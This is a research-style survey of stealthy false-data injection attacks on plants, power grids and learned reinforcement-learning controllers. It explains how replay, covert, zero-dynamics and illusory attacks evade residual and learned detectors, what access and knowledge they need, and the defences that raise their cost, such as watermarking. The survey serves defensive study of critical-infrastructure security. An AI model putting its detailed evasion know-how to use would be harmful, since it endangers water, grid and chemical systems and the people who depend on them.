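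Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, placed an estimator in front of a trained pendulum-balancing policy. They kept the policy fixed and trained the estimator against an attacker that was also learning. The policy received the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and the attacker could alter only the sine. True values must satisfy sin² + cos² = 1, so a false sine can violate this relationship, much as a false flow reading violates a mass balance.

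The attacker learned to topple the pendulum when the controller had no state estimator, changing the sine reading of the pendulum's angle by at most twice its normal standard deviation. Adding an estimator usually restored nearly all of the policy's reward when the perturbations were small, but it failed when they were large.

### When the attacker designs for the filter

Diffusion-based filters had looked very strong in Pong, but the attacks in those tests added noise that made the images unlike anything the game could produce. Sun and Zheng noted this weakness and described attackers who manipulate the belief as an open problem.

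The following year, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack that avoids it. A diffusion model generates false images that are realistic and consistent with the policy's earlier inputs. In a driving example, it removes a pedestrian from the camera image. The attack cut rewards by more than half in various environments and broke the existing defences, including the diffusion-based ones. However, the attacker needs access to the policy, the defences and the true state at every step.

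The experiments used images, but the same reasoning applies to plant readings. A filter removes perturbations that don't fit its model of the plant, so it won't remove false readings that describe a different but physically possible state.

Conventional control offers more direct evidence. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues trained neural networks to attack an extended Kalman filter and the chi-squared test on its residuals. The training rewarded false readings that increased the estimation error while keeping the residuals small. The attacker needed the estimator's model but not a separate model of the plant.

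With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the trained attack toppled a simulated pendulum in all 100 runs without being detected. It also pushed a simulated car more than 10 m from the centre of its lane in all 100 runs, using only two of the car's three sensors. One version of the attack worked without access to the filter's current estimate. Both systems had conventional controllers. Damage would probably build up more slowly in a water tank, which lacks the instability that makes a pendulum fall once its controller is misled.

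A filter's delay can also force an attacker to start early. Ma and colleagues attacked a collision-warning system whose Kalman filter combined camera and radar data. They altered only the camera data, aiming to suppress ten consecutive warnings over half a second so that the driver would brake too late. One warning still appeared when they started at the beginning of that half-second, but starting 1.25 seconds earlier suppressed all ten, even though the radar readings were correct.

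This system was easier to attack because it did not check the filter's residuals. The attacker needed to be able to change the camera's values by up to 18 m or 18 m/s, and a residual check would probably have caught such large changes.

A biased estimate can also undermine later safeguards. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), false readings made a pendulum's state look safe, so the safety filter let unsafe commands through.

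### What remains untested in plants

None of these studies compares raw and filtered inputs for a learned controller of a water works, power grid or chemical plant. ARMOR comes closest, but it deals with drones, which can crash within seconds, whereas many plants change over minutes or hours. A slow plant can tolerate more lag, so its filter can use a lower gain, which protects better against brief perturbations. However, a steady bias also has more time to pass through the filter. The neural grid estimator described earlier was tested on infrastructure data, but no controller used its output.

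To compare the two inputs fairly, researchers would train one policy on raw readings and another on filtered estimates, using the same simulated plant and the same exposure to attacks. They would then search for new attacks against each complete system, including slow biases that keep the filter's residuals below the alarm threshold.

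## What can an attacker who knows the physical model still do unseen?

The stealthy attackers described so far changed the residuals but kept them small, so a lower alarm threshold reduced the damage. An attacker who knows the physical model can sometimes attack without changing the residuals at all. Lowering the threshold then only causes more false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about linear plants and tests of conventional controllers, but one set of experiments covers learned policies.

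### The unchanged-residual theorem

The best-known result concerns power grids and comes from *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009). It uses the simplified grid model from earlier, *z* = *Hx* + *e*, and the estimate *x̂* = *Gz*, where *G* is the matrix from the least-squares formula. If the readings fit a state exactly, least squares returns that state, so *GH* is the identity matrix.

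Suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of numbers with one entry for each unknown in the state.

1. The new estimate is *G*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*.
2. The new residuals are (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*, the same as before.

The attacker can make *c* as large as they like. A real change of *c* in the state would change the readings by exactly *Hc*, so the estimator can't distinguish the attack from a real change. Chi-squared, CUSUM and likelihood tests give the same result as they would without the attack, because they all use the residuals, which the attack doesn't change.

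For example, three flow meters on one pipe all measure the same flow, so *H* is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average reading. Each meter has noise of 0.1 litres a second. With two degrees of freedom and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chi-squared test raises an alarm when *J* exceeds 9.2.

| Attack | Readings (l/s) | Estimate | Residuals | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 2 |
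| 2 added to all three | 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 2 |
| 2 added to the first two | 12.1, 11.9, 10.0 | 11.3 | 0.8, 0.6, −1.3 | 269 |

An attacker can add 2 to all three readings without being detected, but adding 2 to only two of them raises an obvious alarm. Even then, a median vote would choose 11.9, which is one of the false readings, and an operator might well blame the one accurate meter.

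The same thing can happen in the three-bus grid. Raising the reading of *P*₁₃ by 0.06 triggered an alarm in about 81% of snapshots. If the attacker also raises *P*₁₂ by 0.06, the loop equation balances again and the alarm rate falls back to 1%. The readings are then consistent with a different phase angle at bus 1.

In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an invisible attack. That means all three meters for the pipe and any two for the three-bus grid. In a large grid, fewer than *m* − *n* may be enough, because each unknown affects only the meters near it.

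An attacker who controls too few meters for a perfectly invisible attack can still mount one that changes the residuals slightly, within the normal tolerance for error.

A trusted channel restricts the attacker because *Hc* must be zero there. One trusted meter on the pipe rules out every invisible attack. In a larger system, ruling them all out requires enough trusted channels to determine the whole state on their own, much as in the earlier analysis of sparse observability.

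The theorem covers only checks based on a single snapshot. The attack still changes the estimate, so a rate limit could catch a flow that appears to jump by 2 litres a second in an instant. To avoid this, the attacker has to change the false state only in ways the plant's real state could change.

### Replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks

A dynamic check compares readings with past readings and commands. Three kinds of attack can still get past it, each under different conditions.

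| Attack | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Plant property it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The sensor channels that would show the damage, and a way to disturb the plant | Little or none | Steady operation, so that old readings still look right |
| Covert | Actuators and every sensor channel they affect | An accurate plant model | A linear response, so that the attack's effect can be subtracted |
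| Zero-dynamics | Actuators only | An exact plant model | An internal motion that the sensors miss and that grows |

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues tested replay and zero-dynamics attacks on a real rig with two pumps and four tanks in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012). Each pump feeds one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side, and each upper tank drains into the lower tank beneath it. The rig had a conventional controller and a stateless test on Kalman filter residuals. They chose part of the alarm threshold for illustration and reported no false-alarm rate, so the results don't show how the test would perform at a practical setting.

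In a **replay attack**, the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back while disturbing the plant. On the rig, the team replaced the readings of one of the two sensors with a recording and then emptied an upper tank. They closed the tap and kept the recording running until the levels had recovered. The check raised no alarm.

The team needed no equations for this attack, but they did need to know how the tanks were connected. Draining the tank affected only the sensor they had falsified. If it had affected the other sensor too, the check might have caught the attack.

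Recorded readings don't respond to new commands. If the operator changes a set point during the replay, the model predicts a change that the recording doesn't show. Watermarking uses this mismatch to detect replays by adding small deliberate variations to the commands.

A learned policy could make replay easier. If a policy has no memory or randomness and the attacker replays all its inputs, it issues the same commands as it did during the recording. The new commands are then consistent with the old readings, even if the plant was not in steady operation during the recording. They would no longer match if the policy also received the time of day or a fresh forecast.

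In a **covert attack**, the attacker alters the commands, calculates how this will change the readings, and subtracts that change from them. For example, an attacker might let extra water into a tank so that the level rises 0.1 mm a second faster, while subtracting that extra rise from the level reading. The controller and the check receive the same readings they would have received without the attack.

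Anand and colleagues note that covert attacks by someone who knows the whole system are provably undetectable and can do unlimited damage. The argument doesn't depend on the type of controller. A learned policy would receive normal readings and issue normal commands, so adversarial training would make no difference.

An attacker who can't alter every affected sensor has fewer options. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker controls only one of two sensors. The attacker can't hide an arbitrary change to the commands, because the other sensor would reveal it. In some plants, though, the attacker can choose a change that doesn't affect the sensors they don't control.

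In a **zero-dynamics attack**, the attacker alters only the commands, choosing changes whose effects cancel before they reach any sensor. In the four-tank rig, an attacker can drive the two pumps so that the lower levels stay almost constant while the upper levels drift. In some plants this hidden motion dies away and does little harm, but in plants with what control engineers call an unstable zero, it grows at every step. At 5% growth per step, the motion becomes 100 times larger in about 95 steps.

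Teixeira and colleagues set up the rig with an unstable zero and attacked both pumps. The residual rose slightly but stayed below the threshold. After about 25 seconds one upper tank was empty, and soon afterwards a pump reached its limit. The plant then no longer behaved like the linear model on which the attack was based, so the check finally raised an alarm, but too late to prevent the damage.

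Zero dynamics attacks used to seem impractical because they required an exact model of the plant. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi, 2025) describes a newer version that needs only an approximate model. Under certain stability conditions, this version keeps the plant's output close to its target until the damage is done, even if the plant is nonlinear.

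An attacker who knows less can still avoid detection by keeping the change in the residual below the alarm threshold. In another test on the rig, Teixeira and colleagues slowly added a constant bias to one pump command and one sensor reading. A tank overflowed after about 155 seconds without triggering an alarm. To choose the largest bias that would go undetected, the attacker needed to know only the long-run effect of a constant bias on the plant and on the residual. A lower threshold would have weakened this attack, unlike the invisible ones.

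### A second check beside the plant

Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, show that in replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks alike, the commands the controller sent and the readings it received fit the plant model, exactly or nearly so. A check that uses only those two signals therefore finds nothing wrong, whatever statistic it calculates. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) likewise defines an undetectable attack in terms of the signals available to the defender. One type of detector may still catch an attack that evades another.

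Xue and colleagues add a second check beside the plant, where it receives the true readings and the commands that actually arrive. It uses a model of the *controller* and raises an alarm if those commands are not what the controller would have sent in response to the readings. For a linear system without noise, they proved that an attacker who adds false signals to the commands and readings can't get past both checks.

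In a simulation of a drone under a conventional linear controller, covert and replay attacks triggered the check beside the plant but not the one beside the controller. An ordinary fault triggered only the check beside the controller. Comparing the two checks can therefore help operators tell faults from attacks, although a replay attack can hide a fault that occurs at the same time. The method also assumes that the set point is zero or follows a fixed pattern, because the equipment beside the plant usually can't receive live set-point changes.

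In principle, the same idea could protect a learned controller. An operator could run a copy of the network beside the plant and compare its commands with those the plant receives. If the policy is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs, though, slight differences between the two networks' readings could cause many false alarms. The method also fails if the attacker physically tampers with a sensor, because both networks then receive the same false value. Xue and colleagues did not test the method with a learned controller.

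### Illusory attacks on learned policies

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how much damage an attacker can do to a learned policy while remaining statistically undetectable. The attacker alters only the policy's inputs. The defender can examine every input the policy receives and every action it takes.

Let *P* be the probability distribution of trajectories without an attack and *Q* the distribution under attack. The attacker minimises the policy's reward subject to

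KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) ≤ *ε*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over normal trajectories. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An attack with *ε* = 0 is a perfect illusory attack, so any detector raises alarms exactly as often with the attack as without it.

This is a stricter condition than leaving the residuals unchanged. Adding 2 to all three flow meter readings passes the residual test, but the readings are still suspicious if the pipe never normally carries 12 litres a second. A perfect illusory attack would have to report each flow as often as it normally occurs.

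A one-step example shows how this limits the attacker. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3. The policy receives the state and chooses one of two actions. Without an attack, its average return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the policy then receives A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which a detector could notice over many runs.

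To remain undetectable, the attacker must show A and B at their normal rates. The attacker does best by always lying when the true state is A and lying only half the time when it is B. The rewards in the table are one set of values that fits the reported returns.

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The policy receives A one-third of the time, as usual, and its average return is 1/6. The attack is still very damaging, but the attacker has to report truthfully in a third of cases to stay hidden.

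Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked learned policies in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a pendulum, and moving two robots. The detector scored how unusual each trajectory looked and applied a CUSUM test, tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

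| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly all the ordinary attacks but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, or less often. Staying hidden barely reduced the damage an attacker could do in the pole task. It reduced the damage greatly for the hopping robot, whose policy kept 71% of its normal reward under the perfect illusory attack. That attack was also allowed perturbations up to five times as large as the other attacks were.

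The learned illusory attacks were tuned to this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch them. The 0% alarm rate for attacks on the HalfCheetah robot is also suspicious, because normal episodes triggered the detector about 3% of the time. A test that also flagged overly predictable readings might have detected these attacks.

Ten people also watched short videos of the pole and pendulum tasks and judged whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos as different, compared with 32% of those showing an illusory attack and more than 80% of those showing an ordinary attack. The participants were graduate students with no experience of such attacks, and some clips lasted only ten frames. An experienced operator watching a familiar plant for hours might do better.

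### Why physical consistency restrains the attacker

In the perfect illusory attacks, the policy received the state of a fictitious system that started from a mirror image of the true starting state and responded realistically to the policy's commands. The policy controlled this system well, while the real system received commands meant for the fictitious one.

How much damage this does depends on how badly the plant needs feedback. For a linear plant with a single state and no sensor noise, let *d* be the gap between the true state and the fictitious one. Both respond to the same commands, so the commands cancel:

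*d*ₖ₊₁ = *A*·*d*ₖ + *w*ₖ − *w*′ₖ.

Here *w* is the real random disturbance and *w*′ is the fictitious one, which must have the same distribution to remain undetectable.

- If *A* lies between 0 and 1, as in a vessel that cools towards room temperature, the gap fades until only the effect of the disturbances is left.
- If *A* is 1, as in a tank, the gap wanders. When each disturbance has a standard deviation of *σ*, the gap's typical size after *n* steps is at most 2*σ*√*n*, plus any gap at the start.
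- If *A* is greater than 1, as in a pole balanced upright, the gap grows rapidly and the system fails.

In the earlier filter example, the tank's level had random disturbances of 0.1 cm per sample. With one sample a second and no initial gap, a perfectly undetectable attacker could typically shift the level by at most 12 cm in an hour. Reaching a typical gap of 30 cm would take more than six hours. The earlier attacker, who kept the residual shifted by 1 mm, reached 30 cm in 50 minutes.

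An attacker who knows the physical model can defeat the detector by keeping the false readings physically consistent, but on many stable or slow plants this constraint greatly limits what the attacker can do by altering readings alone. An attacker who can also operate a pump or valve is far more dangerous, because they can cause damage directly and use the false readings only to hide it.

An attacker who takes over a running plant also has to start with false readings close to the true state, or risk a visible jump. The attacker in the experiments did not face this constraint because it controlled the policy's inputs from the first step of each episode, so the policy had no earlier true readings for comparison.

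### Which assumptions fail in real plants

**The attack assumes that the attacker's model is exact.** Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and that this information is normally available only in control centres. An attacker who has to learn the model from data therefore faces a trade-off between damage and stealth, because model errors are more likely to reveal a larger attack. Suppose the attacker in the three-bus grid raises *P*₁₃ by 0.06 but, because of a 10% model error, raises *P*₁₂ by only 0.054. This leaves a mismatch of 0.006, which raises the alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. If the attack is ten times larger, the mismatch is 0.06 and the check catches it in about 81% of snapshots.

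Some attacks are designed on the assumption that the plant is linear, but large attacks push a plant into conditions where a linear model no longer holds. Liu and colleagues say that attacks based on the simplified grid equations may have limited effect on large grids. This is not a reliable defence, because they also cite an attack that uses the full nonlinear equations and requires less knowledge of the grid than their own targeted attacks.

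**Physical limits on pumps, valves and tanks can expose an attack.** In the four-tank rig, the attack became visible once a tank was empty and a pump was at full speed. Teixeira and colleagues warn that oversized actuators give an attacker more time before this happens. These limits don't protect a tank that can overflow before any pump or valve reaches its limit.

Liu and colleagues point out that control-room operators usually take part in decisions, and that experienced ones may notice something odd even when the residuals look normal. A learned controller that acts on readings without waiting for approval removes that safeguard.

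The assumption that an attacker has an exact model holds most often where the physics is simplest. Anyone can guess that three meters on the same pipe should agree, and maintenance won't change that. Those meters are therefore protected only if the attacker can't alter all three, whether or not the model is secret.

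## How much access, knowledge and time do the checks cost an attacker?

A check that an attacker can evade is still useful if evading it is difficult. The difficulty depends on how many channels the attacker has to alter, what they have to know about the plant, how long they have to watch it to find out, how long the damage takes, and how likely each attempt is to set off an alarm.

The evidence on the access, knowledge and time an attacker needs to evade the checks comes from plants under conventional control, simulated grid readings with no controller acting on them, and proofs. Some of the proofs also cover learned controllers.

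### The security index

The **security index** of a component is the smallest number of components, including that one, that an attacker must control to attack it without being detected. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 measure for power-grid sensors, which later work extended to plants that change over time. An index of 1 is the worst case, because the attacker needs to control only that component. If no undetectable attack on the component exists, the index is infinite.

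In the three-bus grid from earlier, true readings satisfy *P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0, so an attacker who raises *P*₁₃ can stay hidden by raising *P*₁₂ by the same amount. *P*₁₃ therefore has an index of 2, as do the other two meters. The table shows how different investments change the index.

| Change to the meters | Index of *P*₁₂ | Index of *P*₁₃ | Index of *P*₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
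| Second meter on the line between buses 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| New meter for the total power leaving bus 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *P*₁₃ becomes a trusted channel | 2 | Trusted | 2 |
| *P*₁₃ and *P*₂₃ become trusted channels | Infinite | Trusted | Trusted |

The second meter on one line protects only that line, because an attacker can still raise *P*₁₂ and lower *P*₂₃ without changing *P*₁₃. The meter at bus 1 costs about the same but protects all three lines, because its reading depends on two flows.

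A whole plant also has an index, the smallest number of sensors that any undetectable attack requires. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) proves that a defender can detect any attack on fewer sensors than the index, and can recover the true readings if the attack covers fewer than half the index. In an example from *Linear system security* (2017), a plant with seven sensors has an index of five, so an attacker needs five sensors to stay undetected but only three to stop the defender from recovering the true readings.

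A plant tolerates *q* falsified channels if its index is at least 2*q* + 1. This condition is another way to express sparse observability. The two-tank plant with three sensors upstream and two downstream has an index of only 2, because an attacker can fake the downstream level by altering both downstream readings.

*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) counts both the commands and the readings an attacker must alter to stay undetected. Suppose a tank has one pump and one level sensor. An attacker who takes over the pump must also falsify the level reading, so the pump has an index of 2. With three level sensors the index is 4, and with one trusted level sensor the index is infinite.

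The index is NP-hard to calculate in general. It covers only attacks that leave no trace, so an attacker who accepts a small residual may need fewer channels. It also treats every channel as a separate break-in, although one compromised PLC may give access to dozens. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* that a similar measure can count such a group of channels as one break-in.

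They also tested undetectable attacks on the kind of software that grid control rooms use, with a network of 27 buses and 40 branches. Very large falsifications went undetected, even though the attacks relied on a simplified linear model and the software's state estimator used the full nonlinear equations. Adding sensors or securing existing ones made the attacks much harder.

### Does it help to keep the model secret?

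Grid operators don't publish their line parameters, and an attacker without them can't directly calculate which false readings will pass. But an attacker may need to know only a small part of the grid. Teixeira and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an undetectable attack on power readings stays undetectable when the grid changes, as long as the change doesn't affect the lines whose flow readings the attacker alters.

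An attacker can also learn the model from old readings. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026), the simulated attacker knew the general form of the power-flow equations, which is in any textbook, but not the grid's layout or line parameters. A neural network learned the rest from 1,440 past snapshots of each of the six grids, which had between 14 and 200 buses.

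Xiao and Weng set the chi-squared test to flag 5% of true snapshots. It passed 95.1% of the falsified ones, so it flagged false readings about as often as true ones. When they tripled the perturbation, it still passed 92.4%. The work needed very little computing power, since it ran on a PC with 16 GB of memory.

Collecting 1,440 snapshots takes a day at one reading a minute and two months at one an hour. The attack passed less often when the attacker had less history. In the main tests the attacker could alter every meter. When Xiao and Weng limited how many it could alter on the 14-bus grid, the pass rate fell gradually at first, then sharply below a critical number of meters.

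An attacker can use the same kind of recording to find out which channels to target. Shinohara and colleagues proved that anyone with a record of a plant's commands and readings can calculate the security index exactly, without a model, if the commands varied enough during the recording. They intended the method for operators, and their proof assumes a linear plant without noise. With noisy data the calculated index could be wrong, as it was for the fitted model of the phone network.

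A check on how readings change over time can be harder to evade than one on single snapshots. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) trained 20 generative models to falsify grid readings. On a 14-bus grid with simplified equations, every model evaded the residual test at least 86.6% of the time. A neural network that learned the time patterns of normal readings missed at most 7.4% of the attacks on that grid and none on a 30-bus grid. On a third dataset, which used the full equations, it missed up to 93.5%, so this kind of check does not reliably make attacks harder.

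### How long does an attacker have to watch?

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse an attacker who first only watches the commands and readings, then replaces both. In their simplest case, the plant has one state and the attacker has to learn one number, *a*, which sets how much of the present state carries over to the next step. If the attacker's estimate is off by *e*, a false reading *V* leaves a residual of

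*r* = noise + *e*·*V*.

The size of the attacker's error therefore determines how easily a check can detect the attack. The analysis covers any control policy, including a learned one.

As a rough calculation, suppose the attacker estimates *a* by least squares from *L* steps, and the false readings later vary about as much as the true ones did. On average, the error in the estimate then adds only 1/*L* of the noise variance to the residual's variance, which is a 1% increase after 100 steps of watching. A test that only measures the variance, like the one in Khojasteh and colleagues' analysis, would need about 20,000 steps, or more than five hours at one step a second, before a 1% increase was even as large as the random scatter in its result.

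A better test checks whether the residuals rise and fall with the readings, as the term *e*·*V* does. The effect is typically about as large as the random scatter in this test if the attack lasts as long as the attacker watched, and three times the scatter if it lasts nine times as long. An attacker therefore has to watch for roughly as long as they want to stay hidden from this test.

An attacker needs longer to learn a larger plant, because the extra variance grows in proportion to the number of coefficients to be estimated. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds that larger false readings are easier to detect. An attacker who learned the plant while it was running steadily could therefore be detected when the plant moves to a new set point.

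All this assumes that the operator's model is perfect. If it is less accurate than the attacker's, its errors hide those in the attacker's model.

### Replayed and constant readings

Many detectors learn normal behaviour from data alone, without a physical model, and these can be much easier to evade. *No Need to Know Physics* tested four of them on data from water systems under conventional control. While a physical attack continued, the attacker replaced the readings sent to the detector with either a recording of normal operation or a constant typical value for each channel. The attacker knew neither the plant's physics nor the alarm thresholds. The table shows the share of attack samples that each detector flagged.

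| Detector | Original attack | Replayed readings | Constant readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern detector on one level sensor | 63% | 7% | 6% |
| Rules mined from 43 channels | 47% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Autoregressive model with CUSUM on one pressure sensor | 28% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Classifier comparing three sensors over time | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Constant readings evade the autoregressive model because it predicts that a flat signal will stay flat, which leaves almost no residual. They also evade the mined rules because many of them apply only when something changes. The attacker reduced the share of flagged samples to 1.4% by altering only four of the 43 channels, spread over at most three of the nine PLCs.

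The classifier detected constant readings because it compares all three sensors with one another and with their values 100 steps later. Without either comparison, it missed constant readings. Replaying all three channels defeated even the complete version, but when the attacker could replay only two, it still flagged 77% of attack samples.

The first three detectors were weak to begin with, and two of them were reconstructions of published designs rather than the original code. The comparison still shows that an attacker needs to know more about the plant when the detector uses a physical model. As in the earlier example, a mass balance exposes a frozen level reading, so the attacker would have to learn how the level responds to the pump.

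### Nine sensor sites out of 87

Real grids don't have instruments at every bus, and an intruder seldom controls all the instruments. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) accounted for both limits in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated a 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses, using a year of hourly demand based on data from PJM, a US grid operator.

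The attacker could read and alter only the instruments at the compromised buses, and did not know the grid's layout, its line parameters or anything about the detectors. A neural network learned approximate power-flow relationships from the compromised instruments' past readings.

Islam and colleagues then ran ten machine-learning detectors on the falsified readings. The detectors had been trained on labelled examples of this attack and seven others, which few real operators would have. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of normal samples, and the measured rate was 5.36%.

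| Sensor buses compromised | Single tests evaded | Error in estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82% | 16% |
| 26 (30%) | 88% | 20% |
| 52 (60%) | 89% | 23% |
| 87 (100%) | 78% | 31% |

On average, the attack evaded 84% of the tests, and it evaded the two conventional residual tests 83% and 86% of the time. More access increased the physical effect but did not always make the attack harder to detect.

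The last column gives the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by total demand. The average was 22%, or about 4.1 GW. Most of the errors cancelled out, so the error in total demand averaged about 15 MW in each direction. An operator would have nearly the right total but place much of the demand at the wrong buses, which could lead to overloaded lines. The study did not simulate how the grid would respond, so the actual harm is unknown.

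The attack may also require more access than the count of nine buses suggests. Each sensor bus has two devices, which report its voltage, the power entering or leaving it, and the flow on every connected line, so the attacker controlled far more than nine channels.

Physics-based checks made cruder attacks much less successful. One attack, designed to fool the attacker's own imitation of a detector, evaded an ordinary graph neural network 90% of the time, but evaded a version that also used the power-flow equations only 12% of the time. Another attack, which generated complete sets of plausible readings, evaded the chi-squared test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when some readings were genuine. The main attack overcame both obstacles by learning the physics, and it evaded even the strongest detector 74% of the time.

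### Evading one test and evading ten

An 84% evasion rate applies to a single test of one hour's readings. If successive tests are independent, the chance of evading ten in a row is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. An operator who reacts to any flag would therefore catch about 83% of attacks that last ten hours.

But with a false-positive rate of 5% per hour, the chance of at least one flag in ten hours without an attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attacked period is only about twice as likely to contain a flag as a clean period, so one flag is weak evidence of an attack.

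Counting flags over a longer period works much better. A week has 168 hourly tests. At the measured rates, a clean week averages 9 flags and an attacked week about 26. If the operator raises an alarm at 19 flags, about 96% of attacked weeks trigger it, compared with 0.2% of clean weeks. The alarm can take several days to trigger, so it helps only if the damage takes longer than that.

The independence assumption probably makes the detector look more effective than it is, because a detector that misses an attack in one hour may well miss it in the next, when the readings are similar. If its result never changed during an attack, the chance of evading ten tests would stay at 84% instead of falling to 18%. False alarms also tend to come in clusters, which would make the weekly count less reliable.

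An attacker who needs only one hour has a 16% chance of being flagged. Even after a flag, the operator may blame a faulty sensor and let the attack continue.

### Time to cause damage

The time an attacker needs depends mostly on the plant. In the 2016 testbed experiments, undetected attacks took minutes to make water dangerously acidic and about 40 minutes on the tank. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a much slower attack on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant with a conventional controller. The attacker gradually increased the bias in a reactor's level reading. The reactor overflowed after 34 hours, and the chi-squared test raised no alarm before the level passed its safety limit.

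A staff member who compared the reading with an independent gauge once every eight-hour shift would have had at least four chances to notice the difference. Azzam and colleagues propose a warning system that doesn't depend on detecting the attack. It continuously calculates whether an undetected attacker could bring the plant to an unsafe state, and how close the plant might already be to one. Operators can use a warning to decide when to gather evidence or take precautions, though it doesn't mean that an attack is under way. Setting the system up for a plant takes considerable human effort.

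Attackers may also have plenty of time to prepare. Razzaque and Hira point to Volt Typhoon, an operation in which intruders established themselves inside US critical infrastructure in advance. Intruders who stay for months could probably record far more than 1,440 snapshots.

The intruders who rewrote PLC programs at US sites in 2026 could alter commands directly. A check makes such an attack harder only if it receives some readings that the compromised PLC can't alter.

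### What each defence adds to the attacker's effort

The table compares what an attacker needs to evade each defence on its own. The figures come from different plants and tests, so they are a better guide to the kind of resource an attacker needs than to the exact amount.

| Defence | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Time and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | The target channel | Normal limits, which are easy to guess | The reading must change gradually |
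| Detector trained on one channel | The target channel | A typical value or a recording | Little of either |
| Detector trained across channels and time | All the channels it compares | A recording of normal operation | Time to make the recording |
| Process model with a residual test | The target channel and any channels linked to it | The model and the threshold | From minutes in acid dosing to 34 hours in a reactor |
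| Grid residual test | As many channels as the security index | Line parameters, or about 1,440 past snapshots | Almost no extra risk of an alarm |
| Grid detector that uses power-flow equations | Instruments at 9 of 87 sensor buses | Power-flow relationships learned from past readings | About a 26% chance of a flag per hourly test |
| Secret process model | Enough access to record commands and readings | A model learned from the recording | Watching for about as long as the planned attack, against the best test |
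| Extra sensor on a separate path | One more channel, if the sensor is well placed | How the new reading relates to the others | One more break-in that someone may notice |
| Trusted channels that determine the whole state | Physical access to the sensors | How to falsify a sensor on site | A visit to the plant |

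## Can the defender make the attacker's knowledge of the plant go out of date?

An attacker who has recorded a plant's readings or learned its model can use that knowledge as long as the plant stays the same. The operator can respond by adding a secret signal to the commands or by changing a physical parameter. Most of the evidence comes from linear plants under conventional control and from simulated grid readings, but one experiment used a learned controller.

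### Physical watermarking

A physical watermark is a small random signal that the operator adds to the commands and keeps secret. Live readings respond to it, but a recording doesn't. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this defence against replay attacks in 2009, and *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) sets out their scheme. The controller computes its usual command *u*ₖ, but the plant receives *u*ₖ + *φ*ₖ:

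*x*ₖ₊₁ = *A*·*x*ₖ + *B*·(*u*ₖ + *φ*ₖ) + *w*ₖ.

Here *w* is a random disturbance and *φ* is the watermark, drawn afresh at every step from a distribution with mean zero. A Kalman filter predicts each reading from the full command, including the watermark.

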